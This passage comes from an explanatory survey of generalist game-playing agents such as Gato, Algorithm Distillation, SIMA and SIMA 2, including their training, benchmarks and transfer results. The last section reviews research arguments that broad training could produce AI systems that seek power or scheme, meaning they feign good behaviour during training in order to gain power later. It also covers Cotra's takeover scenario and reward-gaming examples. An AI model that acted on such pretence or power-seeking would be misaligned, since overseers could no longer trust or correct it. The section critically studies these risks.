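where $s_l$ is the token at place $l$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network gives it. The term $m_l$ is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 otherwise, so the network learns what the expert did next but not what the expert saw next.

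The network can process at most 1,024 tokens at once. Each step of a Procgen game takes 18 tokens, 16 for the 64-by-64-pixel image and one each for a separator and the action, so the window covers fewer than 60 steps of a game that can last 1,000. To show Gato which task it faces, its developers put a recording of a successful attempt at the start of the sequence.

### Scores on the training tasks

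Gato's developers scaled scores on the control tasks so that random play counts as 0% and the expert as 100%. Gato's average score reached 50% on about 450 of the 604 tasks. This threshold is lower than it sounds, since Gato would reach it by scoring 600 on a task where random play scores 200 and the expert scores 1,000. Levels of DeepMind Lab, the 3D world behind DMLab-30, make up 254 of the 604 tasks, so they strongly affect the count.

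| Domain | Tasks | Gato's results |
|---|---:|---|
| Atari | 51 | Human level or better on 23 games, and more than twice the human score on 11 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | Above 50% of expert on 44 tasks, above 80% on 35, above 90% on 3 |
| DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies) | 30 | Above 50% of expert on 21 tasks, above 80% on 18 |

Gato controlled a real robot arm to stack blocks with shapes it had not seen in training. It succeeded 50.2% of the time, compared with 49% for an earlier specialist also trained by imitation. Neither stacks blocks reliably, but matching a specialist with one network that also plays Atari is a real achievement.

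A network of the same size as Gato, trained only on Atari recordings, reached human level on 44 games, nearly twice as many as Gato. This suggests that training on many tasks reduced Gato's Atari performance, at least at this size. One reader took the opposite view in a LessWrong discussion of the release, *A Generalist Agent*, finding it highly non-trivial that adding tasks did not reduce performance on earlier ones.

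### Transfer to new tasks

To test whether training on many tasks helped Gato learn new ones, the developers held out four tasks and fine-tuned a smaller version, with 364 million weights, on recordings of each. They compared it with an identical network that started from random weights. Pretraining helped on three of the four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, assembling parts with a simulated arm, and collecting apples in DeepMind Lab.

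Pretraining did not help with the Atari game *Boxing*, where the network with random starting weights did better than every pretrained one. *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gato's developers attributed this to "pronounced differences in the visuals, controls, and strategy" between Atari games. Choosing different pretraining data made no difference. The multi-task IMPALA agent had similar trouble with Atari, where sharing a network among games that have little in common also hurt performance.

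Gato's clearest success was on the real robot. It had trained on stacking a red block on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. The new task used the same arm, camera and blocks, so Gato had already learned most of what it needed before fine-tuning.

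The developers trained networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion weights. For the same amount of data, the larger networks scored higher on average across the training tasks.

### Why imitating experts gives little reason to experiment

In the earlier example of a locked room with five keys, an expert trained on one such room picks up the right key and leaves, so recordings of that expert contain no failed keys. An imitator trained on recordings from many rooms that look the same but have different correct keys can do no better than choose each key a fifth of the time. If the first key fails, the imitator is in a situation absent from its training data, and the loss has never favoured one response to failure over another.

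Gato's data made this worse. Many of its recordings came from agents that were still learning, which would have included plenty of failures. But where rewards were available, the developers kept only episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert's return. This is a sensible way to train a good imitator, but it removes most of the evidence of how the experts learned.

Gato's context window is also shorter than most episodes, so it usually doesn't contain an earlier attempt. Even when it does, the input leaves out rewards, so it often wouldn't show that the attempt had failed.

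### Algorithm Distillation: imitating learners

Imitation can teach a network to experiment if the strategy it copies does so. Duan and colleagues trained a bandit network to copy the Gittins index, which is such a strategy, and the network matched it. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to ordinary reinforcement learning in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They recorded agents throughout training, from their poor early episodes to their good final ones, and trained a transformer to predict the next action in the record. The loss is the same kind as Gato's, and only the recordings and the window length differ.

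The recorded agent keeps getting better, so to predict its next action well, the transformer must infer from recent episodes how good the agent has become and predict a slightly better action. At test time the transformer's weights stay fixed, but its own attempts fill its context window, and it continues the pattern of improvement.

One of the test worlds is Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent knows only its own position, starts in the middle each time, and has 20 steps to find the square that gives reward. An expert walks straight to the goal, while a newcomer has to search, remember where it found the reward, and go back there.

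Laskin and colleagues compared a transformer trained on learning histories with one trained only on expert recordings. The expert-trained transformer resembled Gato but had the advantages of receiving rewards and having a window that covered several episodes. Its performance stayed flat or got worse from episode to episode in Dark Room, a harder version of Dark Room, and a 3D maze with a hidden platform, while the transformer trained on learning histories improved in all three. When the researchers filled each network's window with mediocre play, the expert-trained transformer stayed at roughly that level, while the other improved until it was near the best possible performance.

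The method depended on both the recordings and the length of the window. The expert imitator also had a long window, but that alone was not enough. Tests with shorter windows showed that the method needed two to four episodes of memory to become nearly optimal.

Their bandit experiment is a good test of whether imitation or reinforcement learning produces more general behaviour. The higher-reward machines were odd-numbered 95% of the time during training and even-numbered 95% of the time at test. RL² did well on the training distribution and worse after the switch. The transformer that had imitated UCB1-style exploration did nearly as well as the original algorithm after the switch. Like Wang and colleagues' agents, RL² had specialised in its training problems, while the imitator had copied a strategy that a person designed for any bandit. Imitation can therefore produce behaviour as general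 as the teacher's, provided that the recordings show how the teacher explores.

The number of training tasks also mattered. A version with an invisible key and an invisible door has 6,561 possible tasks. Laskin and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of these tasks, then tested each transformer on held-out tasks for 300 episodes.

| Training tasks | Improvement on held-out tasks |
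|---|---|
| 1, 9 or 18 | None |
| 37, 75 or 151 | Some, but poor scores overall |
| 1,212 or 2,424 | The best results |

This is more direct evidence than the XLand comparisons, because the experiment measures improvement over repeated attempts as the number of tasks grows. But all the tasks share one small grid and one rule, so it shows that training on many tasks produces search within a family of tasks, not that the searching would carry over to a different game.

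According to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), the method can also require training thousands of agents to collect the recordings, and the network's ability to improve from memory can fade as training continues and it starts relying on its weights instead.

### Would scale be enough?

Two days after Gato's release, Nando de Freitas, one of its developers, replied on Twitter to a sceptical article: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" (Science Times, 2022). He went on to list the remaining work, including bigger and more efficient models, smarter memory, more modalities and "INNOVATIVE DATA".

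The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* that nobody yet knew how to build a system with the flexibility and resourcefulness of human intelligence. He thought it fair to pursue scale as one hypothesis among several, but not to declare the question closed. He later acknowledged in *What game over for the latest paradigm* that bigger models had "so far" kept doing more impressive things.

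*One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took a middle position. It argued that one giant network doing what 600 small ones could do was of little interest, but that the results on the three held-out tasks where pretraining had helped were much more interesting.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "scale" includes. Gato's results support the claim that larger networks imitate better, but they come from only three sizes, and none of them concerns learning by trial and error. Laskin and colleagues got small networks to improve through trial and error by changing the data and lengthening the memory. Both changes are on de Freitas's list, so the result fits the list as a whole but counts against size alone. It doesn't prove that size alone would fail, because a much larger network trained on expert recordings might pick up trial and error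 from the occasional expert who makes a mistake and recovers. Nobody in this exchange had tested that.

### Later imitation agents and unseen games

Gato was never made public, but Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) built a similar open agent, JAT, described in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*. Sridhar and colleagues tested JAT on held-out Atari games and robot-arm tasks. It failed on most of them, even after fine-tuning on demonstrations and even with five to ten times more pretraining data.

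A much simpler method did better. It has no neural network policy at all: it finds the moment in a few demonstrations that most resembles the current one and copies the action taken there. Sridhar and colleagues then combined this rule with a pretrained transformer:

$$\pi(s) = e^{-10d}\,\pi_{\text{copy}}(s) + \left(1 - e^{-10d}\right)\pi_{\text{net}}(s)$$

Here $d$ is the distance, between 0 and 1, from the current situation to the nearest recorded one. At a distance of 0.05 the copied action gets 61% of the weight, and at 0.3 it gets 5%. The combination beat copying alone, but without the copying term the agent played unseen games no better than chance, so pretraining on 145 tasks had taught the network to improve on a good example but not to play well without one. The method also performed poorly with new robot bodies and on two Atari games with very long episodes.

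Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, reduced the dependence on examples. They recorded experts while adding varying amounts of noise to their actions. From a shuffled sample of steps from a task, the network learns to predict the action the expert would take in a given situation without the noise. The network has 928 million weights and was trained on 209 tasks, from driving to heating control, with another 46 held out. With 2,500 steps of expert play in memory, it reached between 78% and 102% of expert performance on the held-out tasks in four of the ten domains, and it did far better than its predecessor, *Vintix*, on unseen robot-arm tasks.

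Starting with an empty memory, the agent roughly matched the prompted score in eight domains and did worse in the two that involve handling objects with robot arms or hands. But matching that score is weak evidence of experimenting, because in several domains the agent played its training tasks at nearly expert level from the first episode and had little to find out. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models still have limited ability to explore at test time. They also note that they had less than one token of data per weight, compared with the roughly 20 recommended for language models, so their results don't show where scaling would stop helping.

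Other developers have used recordings of people. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 games, in which players show their controller inputs on screen. The researchers held out one game at a time, fine-tuned the pretrained network on it, and compared the result with a network trained from scratch on the same recordings. Pretraining raised the success rate by an average of 10% in a dungeon game seen from above and 25% in a 3D action game. These are relative gains, so a 25% gain turns a 40% success rate into 50%. In the action game, with 30 hours of recordings, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks specific to that game. Many games involve combat and navigation, but the network still had to learn the new game's own rules from that game's recordings.

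Casual players fail and try again, so these videos should contain the trial and error that Gato's data lacked. The network can't use that information because it acts on a single frame and has no record of what it has just tried. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from adding more frames and describe the agent as quick to react but unable to plan. It also can't follow instructions, which DeepMind's SIMA agents learned to do from recorded human play.

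*Game-TARS* (2025) reports near-human or better play on most of the unseen browser games in its test set. However, it counts the best of at least five runs, which overstates reliability much as the ten-attempt rule did for the *Super Mario Bros.* agents.

Some developers have returned to letting agents learn from their own attempts. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a robot-arm agent that learns a new task from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, then practises it on real robots to produce more training data. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) covers an agent that began as a model of text and images and then learned from recordings of robot control, games and computer use. After this imitation stage, the agent is capable but "rarely exhibits robustness to mistakes", which its developers attribute to a lack of varied data. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in simulators,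 where it experienced the results of its own errors.

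## SIMA and SIMA 2: following instructions in many commercial games

Gato learned mostly from recordings of other agents. Google DeepMind (2024) announced SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) in March 2024. It also learned by imitation and without rewards, but from recordings of people playing commercial video games. It was meant to carry out typed instructions such as "go to your ship" or "get raspberries", whether or not doing so helped to win the game.

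### Screen and instruction in, key presses out

SIMA receives the screen image and an instruction, and outputs key presses and mouse movements. It gets no score and no information about the game's internal state, and the game keeps running while the network computes its next action. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) used this interface for seven commercial games and four research environments. The games include *No Man's Sky*, in which players fly between planets, *Valheim*, a survival game in a Norse world, and *Goat Simulator 3*, in which the player controls a destructive goat.

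For some recordings, people played freely and described afterwards what they had done. For others, they worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other playing. The pairs gave cleaner data, because a description written afterwards may not match what the player was trying to do. Most of the instructions SIMA learned take less than about 10 seconds to carry out.

An imitator can do well on such data while ignoring the instruction. If a scene contains a carrot, a knife and a chopping board, cutting the carrot is a good guess whatever the text says. SIMA counters this with classifier-free guidance, which compares the network's output with and without the instruction:

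$$\ell_{\text{guided}} = \ell(\text{image}, \text{text}) + \lambda\left[\ell(\text{image}, \text{text}) - \ell(\text{image})\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the score the network gives an action before it converts scores into probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If an action scores 2 without the instruction and 3 with it, and $\lambda$ is 1, the guided score is 4. An action that scores the same either way keeps that score. SIMA did noticeably worse in the research environments without this correction.

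Abi Raad and colleagues tested the agent on 1,485 tasks in seven of the environments. Software marked some of the tasks, and people who knew the games marked the rest from video. Judges failed an agent that did something irrelevant before completing the task, and many tasks in the research environments ended in failure as soon as the agent interacted with the wrong object. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent follows instructions, but it penalises trial and error, so under the same rule an agent in the locked room would fail for trying one wrong key.

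### One agent for all the games, or one for each

Abi Raad and colleagues also trained an expert agent on each environment. SIMA, which trained on nearly all of them, did 67% better than the experts on average, with a statistically significant advantage in each of the seven test environments. The gain is relative, so if an expert succeeded 20% of the time, a gain of this size would put SIMA at about 33%.

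This is a fairer comparison than the one for DMLab-30. SIMA and the experts used the same pretrained vision networks, and nearly all of them trained for 1.2 million steps, so neither pretraining nor the length of training explains the gap. But SIMA had more recordings in total, and an expert that trains repeatedly on a small set may overfit. To limit this risk in *Goat Simulator 3*, where they had little data, the researchers stopped training the expert at 400,000 steps, when it performed best. They also trained each expert only once, but trained SIMA three times.

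Gato had the opposite result on Atari, where a network trained only on Atari games did better than the generalist. The SIMA games have more in common than Atari games do, since they all show a 3D world from a player's point of view, and in most of them the left mouse button grabs or uses things.

The researchers then trained agents on all the environments but one and tested them, without further training, on the one left out. These agents almost always beat an agent that received no instructions, and in some environments they matched the expert. They could do things that work the same way in most games, such as walking down a hill or grabbing an object of a named colour. The experts were better at skills specific to their own game but worse at these common ones.

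Most of these tests are flawed because the vision networks had already trained on images from some of the games, in some cases including the game left out. *Goat Simulator 3* is an exception, because the networks had not trained on any images from it. The agent did about as well as the expert there, but the expert had trained on so few recordings that it was a weak baseline.

Pretraining helped too. When Abi Raad and colleagues replaced the pretrained vision networks with one trained from scratch, performance fell overall, although in three of the seven environments the difference could have been chance. On a separate set of *No Man's Sky* tasks, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced human players and 11% for an agent given no instructions. Some of the players failed because they did something unnecessary first, such as opening the starship menu before recharging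 a mining tool.

### SIMA 2: a language model that learns to play

In November 2025, DeepMind presented *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025), a version of Gemini, its model of text and images. It is based on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model that responds quickly. The model writes its actions as text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements, so the same model can also reason in writing and talk to the user. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it correctly identified the red house.

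Training began with recordings of human play, which Bolton and colleagues mixed with ordinary Gemini pretraining data so that the model would keep its other abilities. They added a smaller set of examples that link words to actions. To make these, a larger Gemini model wrote reasoning and dialogue for successful recordings, using only what the player could see at the time. Some of the examples show a player correcting an error, so if SIMA 2 recovers from its mistakes, it may be copying that behaviour as well as drawing on text about people who kept trying.

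The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved game, an instruction and a program to check the outcome. People explored random saved games and suggested many of the tasks, and the researchers discarded any that a person couldn't finish in time. The agent earned reward for completing a task or for correctly answering a question about what was on the screen. This stage used only the ten training environments, seven of them commercial games.

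Bolton and colleagues made the tests harder than in 2024. In some tasks, the on-screen sign of success had to stay visible for several seconds, and in others the agent failed if it kept acting after it had finished. On these tests, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the training games and came close to experienced human players. The players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and did better without the limits. SIMA 2 still had the most room to improve in combat and resource gathering.

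### Games it had never played

The researchers kept two games out of training for testing. One was *Minecraft*, in which they chose 50 types of task, each with 15 starting configurations. SIMA 1 had some success in two of the 50 types and SIMA 2 in 26. These counts don't measure how reliable the agents are. If one success in 15 runs is enough, an agent with a 5% chance of success on each run would still be counted as having some success in a task type about 54% of the time.

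The other was *ASKA*, a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village. SIMA 1 could do little there beyond opening the map or picking up a nearby object. SIMA 2 could find a campfire that was out of view and choose the right buttons in menus it had never seen. Its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games.

For comparison, the researchers recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. On their first attempts, their success rate was about 19% on 16 *Minecraft* tasks and 32% on 25 *ASKA* tasks. Bolton and colleagues conclude that the agent's first performance in a new game is approaching a person's, but they warn against comparing the numbers too closely. People were more likely to run out of time, while the agents failed through "suboptimal exploration". People also improved so fast that after two or three tasks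 they no longer counted as beginners.

The difference in how they failed is the paper's only evidence about experimentation, and Bolton and colleagues leave measuring it to future work. SIMA 2 keeps only a short record of recent play, which lets it respond quickly but leaves it poorly equipped to experiment for long. In one demonstration, a larger Gemini model watched the game, gave SIMA 2 instructions and kept a written summary of what had happened. The pair played a guessing game, exploring the world and asking a person questions until they identified the object the person had in mind.

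Reading on-screen text can also replace some experimenting. In *The Gunk*, another game outside its training, SIMA 2 had to clean up slime with a suction device. It worked out from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen that it should hold down the mouse button. The Adaptive Agent, which learned hidden rules by trial in XLand 2.0, would have had to discover this by trying different inputs. A person guided SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes of *The Gunk* with a series of instructions, so the result is little evidence of whether it could have kept going alone.

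Pretraining alone did not enable the Gemini models of 2025 to play these games well. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the tasks in the training games and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, although the researchers put considerable effort into the prompts. Newer models do better in at least some games. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), without special training, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.473 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.463 on five small games. Those games are much simpler than *No Man's Sky*, so the scores are not comparable with the 7.0%.

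Some of the difficulty is speed. A survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, describes a test on four sets of games in which GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell 34.5 points to 17.6 when the games kept running while it computed its answer. The score of a much smaller model trained on gameplay fell 4.4 points to 29.5. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called playing in real time from the screen alone "hard mode", according to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

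### Practising without human examples

Bolton and colleagues also let SIMA 2 practise in *ASKA*, with Gemini models choosing the tasks and judging the results. A task setter uses the current state of the game to propose an instruction that the agent can probably carry out. After SIMA 2 attempts it, a judge scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, giving points for completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The scored attempts become training data for the next version of the agent. The task setter can also use test results to concentrate on weak skills, which gives the agent a curriculum, much as the task filter did in XLand.

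The researchers first tried the loop on a fixed set of *ASKA* tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. The original agent reached a score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it reached 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours.

The same judge guided the training and produced the scores, so the agent may partly have learned what that judge rewards. Bolton and colleagues had adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A better check came after training with the full loop, including the task setter, when a person instructed the agent through the early stages of *ASKA*. Within an hour it had built a shelter, getting much further than SIMA 2 had without practice.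 The game itself checks whether a player has the materials for a shelter, so errors by the judge can't explain this progress.

The researchers repeated the loop in worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive 3D scene from text or an image. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes and improved on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The same judge scored these tasks, most of which involved finding the way to something, such as a red mushroom. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes a successor to Genie 3 with sound and more advanced physics, which DeepMind presented in October 2026.

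This improvement came entirely from changes to the weights, so it is closer to fine-tuning than to the Adaptive Agent's learning from memory. The agent got better at *ASKA* by practising it, and might have to practise again in a different kind of game. The gains in natural landscapes show that some of the practice carries over, at least for navigation.

### The cost to other abilities

Training a language model on key presses can damage what it knew before. Bolton and colleagues tested SIMA 2 on coding problems, competition mathematics and difficult science questions. The table shows the change in score as a share of the original Gemini model's score.

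| Test | After learning from examples | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

A model that had answered 60% of the science questions correctly would now answer about 48%. Bolton and colleagues call the reductions in mathematics and science modest, and they are compared with those in other agents, since training only on actions can wipe out a model's ability to hold a conversation. The drop in science would still matter to anyone who wanted one model for both playing games and answering questions. The researchers found it crucial to mix in pretraining data, but they report scores only for models trained with it, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

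### Pretraining or many games?

SIMA 2 generalized better than SIMA 1, but too much changed between them to say why. SIMA 2 drew on Gemini's knowledge, learned from examples of written reasoning, used reinforcement learning and trained on a slightly different set of games. Bolton and colleagues didn't train a version on fewer games, so we can't tell how much the number of games mattered.

The two held-out games don't settle the question either. There is a lot of text and imagery about *Minecraft* online, so Gemini's pretraining probably helped a great deal there. Gemini would have known less about *ASKA*, which only became available in June 2024. But *ASKA* is a Viking survival game like *Valheim*, which was in the training set, so success in *ASKA* could come from broad skill or from its close resemblance to *Valheim*.

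The low scores of the untuned Gemini models show that SIMA 2 needed training on gameplay, but not that it needed ten environments. A Gemini model trained on *Valheim* alone might also do well in *ASKA*. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of the same model for the same time on one, three and ten games, then test them on new games. SIMA 1's 67% advantage is evidence that variety helps, but SIMA 1 had much less pretraining. A model that already knows what a campfire looks like may gain less from seeing campfires in several games.

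### Studies in 2026 that varied the number of worlds

Luo and colleagues' survey describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that comes closer to separating these causes. The study covered 120 combinations of data volume, variety of worlds and model size. More data improved performance in the training games, while more variety improved performance in related new games, with limited gains in very different ones. Early in training, the models learned how the controls work, which helped in many games. Later they learned about particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds and similar ones.

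A model may not need training on many games to transfer between two closely related ones. *GameWAM* (2026) trained a model on *Minecraft* and then tested it, without further training, on *VoxeLibre*, a similar block-building game. The model chopped down a tree in 85% of attempts and killed a cow in 10%.

Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, tested whether reinforcement learning in small, purpose-built games would help in commercial ones. They trained a language model with 9 billion weights on 6,044 recordings of human play, then with reinforcement learning in 16 simple games covering aiming, combat, driving, navigation and menus. Their main test was 300 *Minecraft* tasks, two thirds of them combat. The table shows the success rates.

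| Stage of training | Combat | Gathering resources | All tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 11.8% | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| After imitation | 12.5% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 52.3% | 10.4% | 38.3% |

Almost all of the gain was in combat. Seven of the 16 practice games involve aiming or fighting, and those skills carried over to *Minecraft*. Practice did far less to improve resource gathering, which often involves searching for something and working out how to get it. On 170 tasks in browser games, success rose only from 13.1% to 15.9%.

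Ouyang and colleagues also measured the effect of breadth by giving every agent 25,600 episodes of practice, spread over 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the games. Agents that practised on more games did better in games outside the set. In *DeliveryGym* (2026), where agents plan deliveries in a simulated city, training on eight city maps instead of one raised their income by 61%, with 2,400 practice attempts either way. Going from four maps to eight added 14%. These experiments are better evidence that breadth itself improves performance than the comparison of SIMA with its experts, because they hold the amount of experience fixed and vary only the number of games or maps.

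As Ouyang and colleagues' agent practised, it more often used several controls at once, for example moving while turning the camera. The share of such actions rose from 64.7% to 93.2% over 100 rounds of training, without any direct reward for them. Ouyang and colleagues measured this general habit of movement only in the practice games, and they didn't measure how the agent responded to failure. It would have had trouble responding well, because its record of the past covers only four turns, each lasting about a fifth of a second in the recordings it learned from.

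Imitation remained essential. In a separate *Minecraft* comparison, a model that first learned from recordings rose from 17.7% to 51.7% over 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, while one that skipped the recordings rose only from 12.7% to 16.7%. Without imitation, the model probably earned too little reward to learn from, as untrained agents did in XLand.

Magne and colleagues' NitroGen learned by imitating videos of more than 1,000 games, but it completed none of the 300 *Minecraft* tasks in Ouyang and colleagues' test. The test put it at a disadvantage, since NitroGen can't read instructions and learned to play with a gamepad rather than a keyboard.

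Language models can also play without any of this training if they get a more convenient interface. In October 2026, four Gemini 4 agents finished *Minecraft* on the Easy setting in about 27 hours. They wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters and died 605 times, at an estimated cost of $520, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. The agents saw no screen and pressed no keys (Claudel, 2026, *Des agents IA de Google DeepMind ont bouclé Minecraft en 27 heures*), so the run tested planning and persistence but not the visual control that SIMA has to learn.

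DeepMind's next step is research in *EVE Online*, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one persistent universe for more than 20 years (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026, *From Atari to EVE Online*). DeepMind wants agents that learn new skills without losing old ones, remember far more than today's models can hold, and plan over weeks or months. The work begins in an offline copy of the game, away from live players.

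## How arguments about power-seeking and scheming used these results

An agent that can plan for months in *EVE Online* would be much more like the systems that worry some AI safety researchers than a CoinRun agent is. These researchers argue that training on many varied tasks could produce systems that seek power (resources, influence or freedom from interference), because power helps with almost any goal. They worry most about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training as a strategy for gaining power later. The main texts making these arguments appeared between 2019 and 2023, and some use game-playing agents as evidence.

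The argument has four premises:

1. Training on many varied tasks selects for general abilities such as planning, experimentation and persistence.
2. Systems with these abilities pursue goals that they represent internally.
3. These goals may differ from what training rewarded, and may reach beyond the end of the episode.
4. A system that has such goals, and understands that it is in training, gains by pretending to behave well.

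### Real agents and an imaginary one

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worked out much of the reasoning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that earn reward, and it might produce a network that is also an optimizer, with an objective that differs from the reward. Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory because they expected such networks mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

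Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) distinguishes three ways AI systems could end up with too much power. They could seek it as a means to other goals, seek it for its own sake, or gain it without trying, for example because people hand it over. Most of the debate had been about the first of these.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a company, Magma, training a model, Alex. Alex learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using a computer. Finally it practises mathematics, programming, games and much else by reinforcement learning, with people judging much of its work. Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training scales far enough, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra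 thinks this exact scenario is very unlikely, but that a more realistic one would lead to the same conclusion if it kept these assumptions.

*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) uses the XLand agents directly. Ngo later revised it with Chan and Mindermann, and the revised version draws more on language models.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the case for catastrophe into a series of premises and gives each a probability. It tries not to assume that AI systems maximise a utility function, which ranks outcomes by assigning each a number. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as related claims, including that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) focuses on pretence during training.

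The table shows which systems four of these texts use as examples.

| Text | Systems | What they illustrate |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | RL² and the bandit agents of Wang and colleagues | The research closest to producing networks that are optimizers |
| Cotra | Alex; the language models GPT-3 and PaLM; OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*; the moved coin, in a footnote | How variety discourages memorising, and how models earn reward in unintended ways |
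| Ngo, first version | The XLand agents; the moved coin | Behaviours that help on many tasks, and goals that generalize wrongly |
| Ngo, revised with Chan and Mindermann | Small networks that plan or navigate; the language models InstructGPT and GPT-4 | Planning, goals that extend to new situations, and knowledge of the model's own training |

### What variety selects for

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why variety might favour networks that search for good actions as they go. Suppose that training can supply $P$ bits of "optimization power", where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. There are $N$ kinds of task, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning the network for each task. It can also spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that supplies $x$ bits of its own by searching whenever it meets a task.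 The best amount of searching is then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

Training has to divide its tuning among all the tasks, but the network can use all of its search on each one. Suppose training has $P = 10{,}000$ bits of tuning in total, and giving the network $x$ bits of search uses $f(x) = x^2$ of them. With 20 tasks, the best network has 10 bits of search, and each task gets 505 bits, compared with 500 from tuning alone. With 200 tasks, tuning alone supplies only 50 bits per task, while a network that relies entirely on search supplies 100.

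Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that every task needs a completely different policy. XLand tasks share their controls, physics and objects, so a single routine, such as shuffling cubes until the goal is met, can help with thousands of them without any search inside the network. Variety can therefore favour general heuristics, which the model omits, as well as internal search.

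Cotra reaches a similar conclusion from language models. A model that predicts only one narrow kind of text, such as wedding announcements, can memorise it, but a model that predicts many kinds very accurately has to learn deeper principles, such as how cause and effect work. Cotra contrasts this with OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which arguably memorised many sequences of moves. The CoinRun experiments support the point about memorising on a small scale, since agents trained on 100 levels largely memorised them and agents trained on thousands did not.

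XLand partly supports the premise that varied training produces general abilities. The 2021 agents used trial and error on tasks unlike those they had trained on, and the Adaptive Agent stopped testing objects once a demonstration had shown it the rule. The evidence for planning is weaker, because the ramp that one agent climbed came from a lucky throw. Nobody measured persistence. Stooke and colleagues concluded only that their results "hint at" a way to train agents with general capabilities.

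Training on varied tasks also does not necessarily teach long-range planning. Cotra assumes that Magma deliberately includes tasks that need it, but the XLand tasks lasted two minutes, and the discount factor made a reward 50 seconds away almost worthless. Adding more tasks like these would increase variety without rewarding plans that span days or weeks.

### Heuristics or goals

An agent could have general abilities without any lasting goal. Ngo distinguishes two ways a policy might choose actions. It can follow heuristics, going straight from the situation to an action, or it can pursue goals, representing the possible outcomes and picking an action by how much it values them. In 2022, Ngo thought most existing policies mainly followed heuristics, but expected this to change as policies learned to act coherently over longer periods.

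Ngo lists three kinds of goals that broad training tends to reinforce: goals that developers mean to reward, such as honesty; goals that come from the way people judge the work, such as looking productive; and goals that help almost everywhere, such as curiosity or making money. Ngo gives the XLand agents' experimentation, tool use and switching to easier targets as an early example of the third kind. But the first version of the paper calls these behaviours heuristics, which by Ngo's own distinction are not goals. XLand shows that broad training reinforces behaviours that are useful on many tasks, but not that the agents came to value the behaviours themselves. The cube episode suggests they didn't, because the agent stopped shuffling once its goal was met.

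The agents also received their goals as input, and in simple tasks they could switch to a new goal partway through an episode. This suggests that they were skilled at pursuing goals, but also that those goals came from the input rather than from any lasting preference.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by what happens inside the system, so behaviour alone can't show whether an agent is one. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. The experiments on the maze-solving network are more useful here than the XLand videos, because Mini and colleagues found a signal for the cheese inside the network and redirected the agent by changing it. But that network was trained on a single game, so the experiments are not evidence that training across many environments produces goals.

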